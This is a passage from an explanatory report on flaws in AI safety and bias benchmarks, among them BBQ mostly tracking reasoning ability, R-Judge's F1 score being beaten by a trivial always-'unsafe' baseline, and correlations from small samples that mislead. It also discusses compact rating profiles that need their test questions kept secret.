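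A benchmark can also measure a different property from the one it is named for. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text doesn't include that information. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score followed scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers of commercial models often report it as their only measure of bias, so a "fairness" rating based on it might mostly repeat the capability rating.

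The form of a test can affect results more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree from whether they shared an answer format and whether they tested the same concept, and found that a shared format had about twice the effect. Results for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark were more alike than results for gender bias on two different benchmarks. A profile that rates gender bias and racial bias separately could therefore mostly reflect which benchmark the assessor chose. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of 26 small models, similarly concludes that the mixing of capability and safety depends heavily on how each set of tests is built.

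On some tests, a model can outscore others without making any judgement. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

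Small samples can also make trade-offs appear where none exist. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and not completing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

A short profile avoids some of these problems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only three ratings to describe most of the differences on their eight benchmarks, and they could estimate those ratings with three fixed tests of 25 questions each. Separate ratings can therefore be produced with little testing. A certifier would still have to name the ratings carefully, because one of the two benchmarks behind the "truthfulness" rating was designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests. The certifier would also have to keep the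 75 questions secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts, or replace them often.
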